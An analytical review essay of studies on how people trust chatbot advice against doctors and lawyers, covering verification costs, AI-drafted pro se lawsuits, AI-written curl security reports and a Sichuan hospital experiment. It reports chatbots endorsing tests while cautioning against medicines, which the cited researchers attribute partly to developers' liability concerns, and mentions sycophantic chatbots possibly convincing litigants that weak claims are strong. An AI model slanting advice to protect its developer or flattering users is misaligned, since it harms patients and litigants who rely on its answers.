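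The format may also have put the lawyers at a disadvantage, since they rarely give clients a one-paragraph answer. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study of sleep advice by Kim and colleagues, in which laypeople found ChatGPT's answers more helpful than those of sleep specialists, while professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful. This comes closer to showing misplaced trust, because it compares lay ratings with those of people who can judge the content.

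### Length, tone and disclaimers

People find longer answers more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations raised participants' confidence in answers from two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but did not make participants any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Length probably helps chatbots in medicine. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that chatbots' answers tend to be longer than physicians' and that readers often judge them more complete.

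Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because people preferred GPT-4o's legal answers, which averaged 124 words, to the lawyers', which averaged 170. GPT-4o's answers were also harder to read by a standard measure, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. But that wouldn't explain the medical experiment, where people preferred the answers they found easier to understand.

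Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, looked at accuracy, tone and disclaimers together. They asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to read 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's high fever. Ten answers were accurate and five were not. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how confident each answer sounded and whether they would follow it. The results below are averages of the published figures for each type of answer.

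| Type of answer | How confident it sounded | Willingness to follow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, confident wording (5 answers) | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Accurate, tentative wording (5) | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording (3) | 4.01 | 2.62 |
| Inaccurate, tentative wording (2) | 4.10 | 3.73 |

How confident the chatbot sounded to participants depended heavily on the answer's accuracy and hardly at all on its wording, perhaps because people hear confidence in an answer they already find believable. Participants were also more willing to follow wrong answers when the wording was tentative than when it was confident. This could easily be chance, since there were only five wrong answers and they differed in much besides tone. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a modest tone protects people from bad advice.

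Trust in the inaccurate answers was about two points lower on the seven-point scale. The errors differed in kind from those in Shekar and colleagues' experiment, which may be why the results seem to contradict each other. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write wrong answers on purpose, and some were crude. One told a person with worsening heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous, and 76.5% of participants disagreed that this was accurate. Another attributed a headache with visual disturbance to "probably just eye strain or dehydration"; 41.7% disagreed that this was accurate, and 35.7% thought it was. GPT-3's errors in the earlier experiment were not deliberate, so they were probably more like the second example.

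These two answers also suggest how people without medical training catch errors. Many people have heard that heartburn can be serious, so they could check the first answer against something they knew. The eye-strain answer fits common experience, which makes it more persuasive and more dangerous. Checking an answer against what one already believes catches mistakes that contradict common knowledge, but it fails when the common belief is itself wrong, which is often why a person needs an expert.

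Explicit statements of doubt seem to lower confidence more than a tentative tone does. In the 2024 study, confidence was lowest when explanations included "I am not sure", higher when they said "I am somewhat sure", and highest when they sounded certain. A word like "probably" is much easier to miss. But lowering confidence only helps if the chatbot expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. If it attaches the same warning to every answer, people who heed it will also reject good advice.

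Disclaimers had no consistent effect in Denecke and Gabarron's study. The share of participants who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across the seven answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 88% across the eight without one. The 89% figure was for an answer that called heartburn harmless, which most participants had already recognised as wrong. Because the disclaimers varied in wording and came with different advice, the study can't isolate their effect. The researchers also judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician, so the study has no professional benchmark. Participants reported only what they would do, so the results describe intentions rather than overreliance.

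### When people know who is advising them

Before chatbots existed, psychologists studied how people respond to advice from machines, with mixed results. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues documented algorithm aversion, a tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on a human. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) reviews this work and cites evidence that the aversion is stronger for tasks that seem subjective. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes a proposal by Longoni and colleagues that people avoid medical algorithms partly because they expect the algorithms to overlook what is unique about a patient.

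Naming the source also changes how people rate a chatbot's answers. Schneiders and colleagues told a second group of 50 people which legal advice came from a lawyer and which from a language model. The model's advice then averaged 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, which is not a significant difference, so the labels removed the lead the model had without them. The lawyers gained more from the labels than the model did, although the statistical evidence for this is weak.

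*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 142 people that separated the effect of a text on trust from the effect of its label. Some participants read health information written by professionals, and others read text from a language model. Each participant saw some of the text labelled as a professional's and some as an AI's, and nobody told them that a label could be false. Trust was higher for the model's text than for the professionals', but either kind of text was trusted more when it was labelled as a professional's. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings.

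Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from whether participants know the source of the answers. People tend to find ChatGPT's text more convincing but trust its name less, so hiding the source favours the chatbot. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* draws the same contrast between two earlier studies. Patients rated AI and doctors similarly when they didn't know the source, but doctors did better when the answers were labelled. However, in a third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, telling 100 participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI had little effect on most ratings. A doctor's label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones.

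These results are all ratings, but Fu and Hanaki measured how far people moved towards advice on a task with known answers. They had 87 students in Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles in which an old language model, GPT-2, had written all, some or none of the text. The students estimated what percentage a human had written, saw another estimate and revised their own. Accurate answers earned them more money. Students who saw estimates from ChatGPT gave them an average weight of 0.592, compared with 0.326 for those who saw estimates from other students.

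ChatGPT's accuracy hardly justified the extra weight students gave its advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its estimates scored 0.721 for accuracy, compared with 0.719 for the other students' estimates. The students' own first estimates were about as accurate, at around 0.71. If the errors were independent, the best weight on either kind of advice was about 0.5, which means the students trusted ChatGPT slightly too much and each other far too little. The high weight on ChatGPT did no harm on average, since accuracy rose from 0.703 to 0.734 in the group that received its advice and from 0.713 to 0.727 in the group that received other students' advice.

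In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions in which some students saw estimates from academic linguists. The students gave the linguists' estimates a weight of 0.551 and ChatGPT's 0.505, a statistically significant difference. ChatGPT's weight was 0.592 in the first experiment, but those sessions took place in 2023 and 2024, so the 2025 figures make a fairer comparison. The linguists' estimates were less accurate than ChatGPT's, scoring 0.692 against 0.722, though the linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate. The expert label therefore led students to give the linguists' estimates more weight than they deserved.

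The students were also more likely to change their estimate when the advice was further from it, but those who did moved a smaller share of the way toward the advice. This suggests that a client whose chatbot and lawyer disagree sharply may consider the surprising advice without fully accepting it. But spotting machine-written news is very different from deciding on surgery or a plea offer, and the linguists had no relationship with the students they advised.

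### Patients who also have a doctor

In studies of patients, people defer much more to professionals. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), Ding and Wang interviewed 48 people in China who had asked a chatbot about their symptoms. The chatbot and the physician seldom disagreed, and when they did, people rarely favoured the chatbot. Most disagreements were about wording, the choice of medication, cost or self-care. People usually responded by asking the physician questions or seeing another physician.

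Participants tended to trust the physician more when the chatbot agreed with the physician. One participant with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news, but both the chatbot and the physician gave recent eating habits as the more likely cause. Because they agreed, the participant accepted the diagnosis more readily and trusted the physician more.

The main exception involved a participant with radiating pain. The chatbot suggested shingles, while the first physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. Another physician later confirmed that shingles can cause radiating pain, and nobody found anything wrong with the breast. The participant trusted the first physician less afterwards, although ruling out a breast problem may still have been sensible. Even in this case, a second physician settled the question, so the participant was not relying on the chatbot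 alone.

Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 people who had used AI to interpret symptoms and had seen a health professional in the previous six months. On a five-point scale, trust in physicians as a source of health information averaged 3.82, compared with 3.66 for chatbots, 3.63 for family and friends, and 3.26 for search engines. Respondents who rated the chatbot's explanations more highly also tended to trust physicians more, but this correlation may only mean that some people are more trusting than others. The survey had no questions about specific disagreements, so the finding that they were rare comes only from the interviews.

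People newly diagnosed with cancer similarly checked chatbots' answers against what their doctors said. Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, interviewed 20 chatbot users at an oncology clinic in Türkiye, all diagnosed within the previous six months. The patients used chatbots to understand test reports, ask about side effects and prepare for appointments. One 34-year-old woman with breast cancer said she had grown more confident in the chatbot because it usually agreed with her physician, though she still trusted the physician more.

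A patient who can't judge a chatbot's answers directly can reasonably assess it by how often it agrees with a doctor they have good reason to trust, much as scientists use trusted colleagues to assess others. But these patients often asked about medical terms and common side effects, where a doctor and a chatbot would usually agree anyway. A good record on such questions may give a patient too much confidence in the chatbot on harder ones, where the two are more likely to differ.

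Other patients trust AI less, or check its answers less. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 39.1% of 115 respondents rated health information from AI less trustworthy than traditional sources, and only 6.1% rated it more trustworthy. But 78.3% had never discussed such information with a health professional. They may have compared the answers with what a doctor had told them earlier, but no doctor could correct a misunderstanding.

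### Why the two kinds of evidence can both be right

Participants in the experiments and the interviews answered different questions. In the medical and legal experiments, they rated one answer at a time, usually about somebody else's problem, and never had to choose between a chatbot and a professional who disagreed. Someone who prefers a chatbot's paragraph to an anonymous doctor's may still follow their own doctor when the chatbot disagrees. Their own doctor has examined them, can answer follow-up questions and will see them again, and a short written answer conveys none of this.

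The interviews may also make patients look more deferential than they are. The interviewer was an oncologist who was treating some of the cancer patients. Alemdar and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made patients reluctant to criticise physicians, and they had people outside the clinical team analyse the transcripts, but this could not recover anything patients had chosen not to say. Some patients had already hidden their chatbot use from their doctors for fear of being judged, as had many of Ding and Wang's interviewees.

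Who took part also matters. Alemdar and colleagues recruited people who had come to the clinic for treatment or follow-up, so they probably missed patients who had refused treatment on a chatbot's advice. Ding and Wang's survey likewise excluded anyone who had used a chatbot and stayed away from professionals altogether. People who volunteer for a study about AI may also like it more than most patients do, which would bias the results in the other direction, toward AI.

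Small interview studies can easily miss an uncommon but important outcome. Suppose that chatbots and doctors clearly disagree in 5% of illnesses, and that patients side with the chatbot in a fifth of those cases, or 1% of all illnesses. If 48 interviewees each described one illness, there would be a 62% chance that none of them had sided with the chatbot. At the same rate, 10,000 out of a million patients would reject their doctor's advice. Some of them would be right to do so, but neither the interviews nor the experiments show how many.

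People can also act on what a chatbot tells them even when they trust doctors more. Alzghaibi (2026), in *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, surveyed 475 people with diabetes or high blood pressure, recruited through online support groups. About 67% felt comfortable relying on a chatbot alongside professional care, but only 45% said they trusted its medical information. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that regular use was the strongest predictor of trust, though people may use chatbots more because they already trust them. It also suggests that people may choose a source they trust enough over one they trust more but find harder to reach.

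## Why an answer costs less to produce than to check

People who doubt a chatbot's answer can ask a professional to check it, but checking it takes far longer than producing it did. Davies sometimes gets 20 pages of AI research from a client who has one question. A chatbot can write those pages in minutes, while a lawyer may need a whole day to examine every argument in them. The client then can't judge the lawyer's reply any better than the original pages. The asymmetry of verifiability is this combination of an answer that takes longer to check than to produce and a reader who lacks the expertise to judge it.

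Writing something that looked expert used to take expertise and time, which kept many bad arguments from reaching readers. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that AI has weakened this filter in science without making papers much easier to check. Legal research has the same problem. A client who had spent a weekend in a law library probably had a serious question, but 20 pages from a chatbot don't show that anyone has thought about the problem.

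### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a piece of advice pays when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss from acting on the error, exceeds the cost of the check:

probability of error × loss > cost of checking

This assumes that the check always finds the error. If it finds only half of all errors, the left side shrinks by half.

Davies's business owner wants to cancel a supply contract because of a late shipment. Suppose a chatbot gives her 20 pages with ten arguments for cancelling, each citing a court ruling. She sends the pages to her lawyer and asks whether she can cancel. The lawyer charges $300 an hour, and cancelling without the right to would cost her $30,000. The times below are illustrative.

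| Task | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner gets the 20 pages from the chatbot | 10 minutes | Almost nothing |
| Lawyer answers her question directly | 30 minutes | $150 |
| Lawyer confirms that the ten rulings exist | 30 minutes | $150 |
| Lawyer reads the rulings and compares them with her contract and the facts | 7.5 hours | $2,250 |

Checking the pages in full costs $2,400. If there is a 20% chance that they are wrong about her right to cancel, acting on them unchecked has an expected cost of 0.2 × $30,000 = $6,000, so the check is worth paying for.

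But she could ask the lawyer, who would find out in half an hour that she had agreed by email to wait another week. If such direct answers are wrong 2% of the time, the remaining expected loss is 0.02 × $30,000 = $600. Checking the pages could save her at most that much, so spending $2,400 on it would no longer make sense. Checking only the argument she finds most convincing would take 48 minutes and cost $240, which would be worthwhile if it removed at least 40% of the remaining risk.

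The model also depends on who pays for the checking. A client who pays by the hour has a reason to send fewer pages. Under a fixed fee, the lawyer bears the cost and has a reason to skim. In a lawsuit, much of the cost falls on the judge and the other side. The insurer Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation from OpenAI after facing 74 filings that Graciela Dela Torre allegedly drafted with ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026). People who don't pay for the checking will send text whenever it might help them, even if reading it costs others more than the sender could gain.

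### Cheap checks and costly ones

Anyone can search for a court ruling and find out for certain whether it exists. Checking whether the judge said what the chatbot claims requires reading the ruling carefully. Deciding whether the ruling helps this client requires legal knowledge and facts that may not be in the 20 pages.

Ma explains why this last kind of check takes so much work when the text is ordinary prose. An author has in mind a set of claims, the evidence for each and the assumptions that connect them, but writes a smooth text that leaves much of this out. The checker has to find the claims, match them with evidence, work out the unstated assumptions and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The next checker has to do it all again. AI-written text may never have had a worked-out argument behind it.

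Davies points out that a client may find a case on a court's website and feel reassured, even though the judge never said what the chatbot claims. Invented cases get most of the attention because they are easy to catch. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts more than a dozen lawsuits by self-represented workers in which judges warned or punished the plaintiffs over fake or misstated precedents. Such counts will miss many real rulings that litigants applied to the wrong facts.

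Even tools made for lawyers have had this problem. Davies cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which three specialised legal research tools gave incorrect or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Current tools may do better, but as AI invents fewer cases, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that only an expert can find.

### Why a correct rebuttal may not persuade

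If the lawyer checks a chatbot's argument and says it fails, the client can't check this either, and may suspect that the lawyer is protecting a fee or avoiding extra work. The client could hear the same thing from an honest lawyer rejecting a bad argument or a self-interested one rejecting anything that came from a chatbot.

This suspicion can greatly weaken the effect of a lawyer's rejection. Suppose a client thinks the chatbot's argument has a 50% chance of being right, and knows that honest lawyers reject 95% of bad arguments and 5% of good ones. If the client is sure that the lawyer is honest, a rejection should lower that chance to 5%. But if the client thinks there is a 50% chance that this lawyer would reject any argument from a chatbot, the client should expect a rejection 97.5% of the time if the argument is bad and 52.5% of the time if it is good. A rejection should then lower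 the chance that the argument is right only to 52.5/(52.5 + 97.5) = 35%, even if the lawyer gives the same correct explanation in both cases.

The client can also paste the lawyer's explanation into the chatbot and get a reply within a minute, which the lawyer needs more time to answer. A second lawyer would have less reason to defend the first one's advice, but would also cost money. These numbers only illustrate how distrust could work. The patients Ding and Wang interviewed usually handled disagreements by asking their physician more questions or seeing another one, so many people may be less suspicious than the client in this example.

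### Self-represented litigants in US federal courts

Federal courts are a good place to test the cost model. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is hard to write without a lawyer. Judges have to read self-represented litigants' filings charitably, so they can't reject a complaint just because it is clumsy. The $405 filing fee doesn't rise with the number of pages. If chatbots have made drafting much easier, more people should be suing without a lawyer, especially in cases where writing the complaint is the main obstacle.

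Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined about 4.6 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. The self-represented share stayed near 11% for almost two decades and was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Self-represented cases reached 41,490 in 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so there is no clear sign in these figures that people were dropping their lawyers.

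Shah and Levy also split 86 types of case into two groups by how often people represented themselves before ChatGPT was released. The self-represented share rose sharply in the group where this had been common, which includes civil rights and foreclosure cases. It barely changed in the other group, which includes patent and product liability cases. Types of case for which courts offer a standard complaint form made up 62.8% of the first group and none of the second, which fits the idea that easier drafting mattered.

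Courts also had more to process in each case. A docket is a court's log of a case, with an entry for each filing, order or hearing. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Because there were also more of these cases, their total entries per court rose by 158%. The average also rose from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases with lawyers, who may be using AI too. An entry can be a brief notice or a long motion, so these counts are a rough measure of judges' work.

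The effect on judges is less clear than some of them suggest. Gizmodo quotes Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, calling AI-generated lawsuits "an existential threat to the federal courts." But Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases were taking about as long to resolve as before the pandemic. Judges may be absorbing the extra work by spending less time on each document or working longer hours, but these data don't measure either.

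#### What the complaints look like

Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025, and 18.0% by early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers, so 18.0% is not the share of self-represented litigants who used AI.

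*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and "other statutory" cases. It flagged complaints using a combination of three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that language models favour and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted that baseline. Among complaints that did not use a court form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points. The table compares flagged and unflagged complaints from the same period, also excluding those that used a form.

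| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff had not appeared earlier in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins could easily be chance, but the difference in dismissals probably isn't. One explanation is that chatbots are good at adding citations but worse at describing the facts that federal courts require to make a claim plausible. Another is that people file weaker cases when drafting takes less effort. Sycophantic chatbots may also have persuaded some people that a weak claim was strong. Cohen-Sasson's data can't separate these explanations, and the outcomes cover only cases that have ended.

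Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases ended. Dismissals were about 60% of outcomes before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. This is consistent with Cohen-Sasson, because flagged complaints made up 17.5% of the finished cases in that comparison, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 points.

#### Other causes, and the case for more lawsuits

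Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy neglected the economy and politics. Household debt grew, people who fall behind on their debts get sued, and many of them can't afford a lawyer. In 2025 the federal government also cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to bring cases themselves.

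The debt argument fits the data poorly, because people whose creditors sue them are defendants. Shah and Levy found that cases with only a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in fiscal 2015 to 2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Financial trouble could still lead people to sue without a lawyer. According to court figures in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, a period that included the Great Recession. The recent rise was much steeper, about 52% between fiscal 2023 and 2025. The retreat from enforcement better explains some of the growth in 2025, but not the increase in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration.

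Georgetown Law also doubts AI detectors, which can mistake non-native speakers' writing for a machine's and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. A detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that false alarms are rare in legal text. But lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints, so the result is weaker evidence about self-represented people whose first language isn't English.

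The strongest objection to this argument is that these lawsuits may not be just a burden. A complaint that takes a judge an hour to read may be the only way for someone with a good claim to be heard. Among cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that settlements rose from about 390 a quarter before ChatGPT to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. The studies don't measure what the settlements were worth to the plaintiffs or how much the dismissed cases burdened everyone else, so they can't show whether this is a good trade.

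Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to remedies. People can now produce a complaint more easily, but the flagged complaints were no more likely to win. Self-represented plaintiffs were already losing 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, long before chatbots, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. The new plaintiffs don't seem to be mainly the poorest, since the share of self-represented litigants with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But many people who earn too much for a waiver still can't afford a lawyer. A dismissed case isn't evidence that they relied too much on a chatbot, because they may have had no better source of advice. The studies suggest that chatbots influence who sues, but they don't show how often people sue against a lawyer's correct advice.

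### Security reports sent to curl

In the open-source project curl, the people who receive AI-written text are experts who can judge it. Curl transfers data over the internet and has an estimated 30 billion installations. Its maintainers ask people to report security flaws, and until early 2026 they paid for genuine ones. Anyone could send a report, from a beginner with a chatbot to a professional researcher.

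In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's security reports were "AI slop" and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people spent at least half an hour each on every report, and sometimes up to three hours. Even if each report took only the minimum of 1.5 hours of combined work, the team spent about 30 hours for every genuine vulnerability. Some members had only three hours a week for curl.

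Measures aimed at the senders did little. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Others suggested a fee that curl would refund for a proper report, which would have shifted some of the burden of checking to the sender, but Stenberg thought it too hostile for an open project. Curl ended its payments at the start of February 2026.

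Then the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop had stopped being a problem in March and that about 15% to 16% of reports were now genuine vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that by May curl was getting more than one a day and he was spending almost all his working time on them.

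If a report still took 1.5 hours to check, finding a genuine vulnerability now took about 10 hours instead of 30, so each report had become more worth checking. But the minimum weekly load rose from about 3 hours, at two reports a week, to more than 10. Genuine reports also create extra work, since somebody has to fix the flaw, find out when it first appeared and write a public warning. More generally, Ma argues that checking keeps up only while the effort per item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within what a community can manage.

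The team could not safely ignore the reports either. In September, a researcher at Anthropic using the company's OSS-Scanner service found a flaw that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. Curl has so many installations that even a small chance of such a flaw justifies reading a report. The maintainers nevertheless refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, which Stenberg called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since October 26, they have asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities publicly so that more people can share the work.

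In a November experiment, OSS-Scanner was better at finding problems in curl than at judging whether they were vulnerabilities. It reported 45 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg gives the maintainers' initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so the scanner had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases. Three other reports were not bugs, and the last was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains part of the gap.

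Many of the reports came with code that reproduced the problem, which makes it easy to confirm that something goes wrong. Deciding whether the problem could harm anyone requires knowing how people use curl. Similarly, someone can find a legal ruling without knowing whether it applies to a client's case.

### Can AI do the checking?

AI can also make checking faster. A lawyer could have a model look up all ten rulings, compare each with the chatbot's summary and mark the doubtful ones, which might cut the work from a day to an hour. Even a poor check is worthwhile if it takes almost no time or money. In the supply contract example, a free check that caught half the errors would save the owner an expected $3,000 if she would otherwise have acted on the pages unchecked.

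Ma gives two reasons not to rely on better AI alone. First, a system that rewards plausible text remains open to people who use worse models or don't care whether the text is right, and the best model's accuracy doesn't help a reader who receives a worse model's output. Second, better generation lets one person produce many more documents, while someone still has to check each one separately. Ma adds that checking a complex claim is harder to split into parallel tasks than writing a plausible one, and cites tests in which AI missed many serious errors in scientific papers.

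The first reason is convincing, and curl's experience with reports in 2025 supports it. The second is weaker because a model can check a thousand documents at once just as it can write them, and results on what models fail to detect go out of date quickly. Curl's reports went from mostly worthless to mostly accurate within a year. Institutions may be slower to change than the models. Cohen-Sasson notes that litigants can start using a chatbot immediately, while courts have to deal with procurement, ethics rules and doubts about reliability.

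Better checking by AI wouldn't fully solve the problem for non-experts either. A business owner who asks a second chatbot to check the first gets another answer she can't judge, and both answers may miss the same fact. A model given only the 20 pages has no access to her email to the supplier.

To address this in science, Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a structured map of its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions. The idea comes from mathematics, where people break long proofs into small statements that the proof checker Lean can verify. Most claims outside mathematics can't be formally proved, so a blueprint would only make them easier to inspect. A chatbot could do something similar for the owner by listing the facts on which each argument depends. She couldn't check the law, but if the list included "you never agreed to a later delivery date", she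 would know it was false.

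## How professionals change their decisions when clients consult a chatbot

A patient whose chatbot has suggested a scan may ask the doctor for one. The doctor might order it because the patient wants it (accommodation), order it mainly to avoid a complaint or lawsuit if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong (defensive practice), or decline (resistance). Accommodation and defensive practice both end with a scan, so researchers can't tell them apart from medical records alone. The doctor might also order the scan because the patient's suggestion makes medical sense.

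The best evidence on how chatbots affect professionals' decisions comes from a June 2025 experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. The experiment, described in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave some patients a chatbot to use before their appointment and compared their treatment with that of other patients.

### The experiment in Sichuan

Patients at this hospital book specialists directly, without a family doctor's guidance, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes. Their average age was 45 and 44% were farmers, so few were likely to be using AI already. A chatbot could probably influence a visit more here than in a country where patients first discuss the problem with a general practitioner.

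The researchers randomly assigned 117 of the 179 physicians to an exposed group and the other 62 to an unexposed group. Patients who booked online with an exposed physician then had a 50% chance of receiving a link to the chatbot, while those who booked with an unexposed physician never received one.

| Group | Physician | Patient received a link | Completed visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment | Exposed | Yes | 5,828 |
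| Control | Exposed | No | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | No | 6,010 |

The main comparison is between the treatment and control groups, which together made 11,666 visits to the same physicians. Comparing the control group with the unexposed group shows whether meeting chatbot users changed how physicians treated everyone else. The physicians did not know about the experiment.

Patients received a link to the chatbot right after booking, on average about a day before the visit, with a message encouraging them to use it. They used it before 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%). Younger people, men, employees and first-time visitors were more likely to try it. About the same share of patients attended their visits in every group, so the chatbot does not seem to have replaced the visit.

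### Advice that favoured tests over medicines

Most conversations consisted of one message and one reply. Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. The chatbot usually brought up tests and medicines itself, but treated the two very differently.

| Topic | Patient mentioned it | Chatbot mentioned it | Chatbot recommended it without caution | Chatbot expressed caution |
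| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic tests | 8.5% | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| Antibiotics | 0.1% | 18.2% | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 0.8% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Other medicines | 11.4% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 69.7% |

The two columns on mentions give shares of all 1,192 exchanges, and the last two give shares of the exchanges in which the chatbot mentioned the topic.

A start-up had built this chatbot on a general-purpose model, so the pattern could have been specific to that product. To check, Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All six endorsed tests without caution far more often than medicines, in 92% to 99% of mentions compared with 10% to 56%.

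The researchers attribute this to developers' fear of liability. A developer might get sued if its chatbot recommends a harmful drug, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. At the time, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an aim. The researchers also argue that the caution varies too much between models to simply reflect medical evidence.

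That variation suggests that developers' choices matter, but it doesn't show that liability is the reason for them. Someone who can't examine a patient has good reason to suggest a test and warn against self-medication, whether or not they could be sued. Phrasing also explains some of the variation. GPT-4o appeared to recommend medicines unusually often, partly because it often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" them, which the researchers counted as a recommendation.

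The scoring rules may also have exaggerated the contrast. A reply that listed tests and their purposes counted as recommending them, and one that said a drug would not work counted as caution. One reply in the caution category told a patient with tooth pain that antibiotics cannot relieve pressure inside the tooth, which sounds more like correct information than excessive caution. Advice can lean heavily in one direction and still be right, and Chinese physicians are known to overprescribe antibiotics. Still, the figures show that many patients went to their appointment after reading a warning about medicines, a suggestion to have tests, or both.

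### Fewer prescriptions, more tests

The physicians' decisions moved in the same direction as the chatbot's advice. The table shows the effect of offering the link, adjusted for differences between patients and between physicians, and the estimated effect on the patients who used it.

| Outcome of the visit | Average | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect among users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
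| Any medicine prescribed | 87% | −4.6 points | −26.7 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points | −12.9 points |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points | −8.9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16.1 points |
| Patient returned within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7.0 points |

The changes in prescribing and testing are statistically significant. The drop in return visits is borderline, and is not significant after adjusting for similarities among patients of the same physician. Spending on medicines fell by about 7 yuan per visit and spending on tests rose by about 6, although the rise could be due to chance. Total spending, which averaged 206 yuan, hardly changed.

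#### From the offer to the user

The effect of the offer understates what the chatbot did to a typical user, because about 83% of the patients who received the link never used it. If the link made no difference to them, the whole effect must come from the remaining 17%:

effect among users = effect of the offer / share of patients who used it

For prescribing, this gives −4.6/0.17 = −27 points, and for testing 2.7/0.17 = 16 points.

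The estimate depends on the link having had no effect on patients who ignored it. This is plausible but not certain, since the hospital's message might have prompted some of them to prepare for the visit or ask a different chatbot. If the message reduced prescribing by 1 point among non-users, they would account for 0.83 points of the 4.6-point drop. That would leave 3.77 points for the users, and the estimate would fall from 27 points to 22 (3.77/0.17). The estimate also applies only to people who chose to use the chatbot. Older farmers who ignored the link might have responded differently if they had used it.

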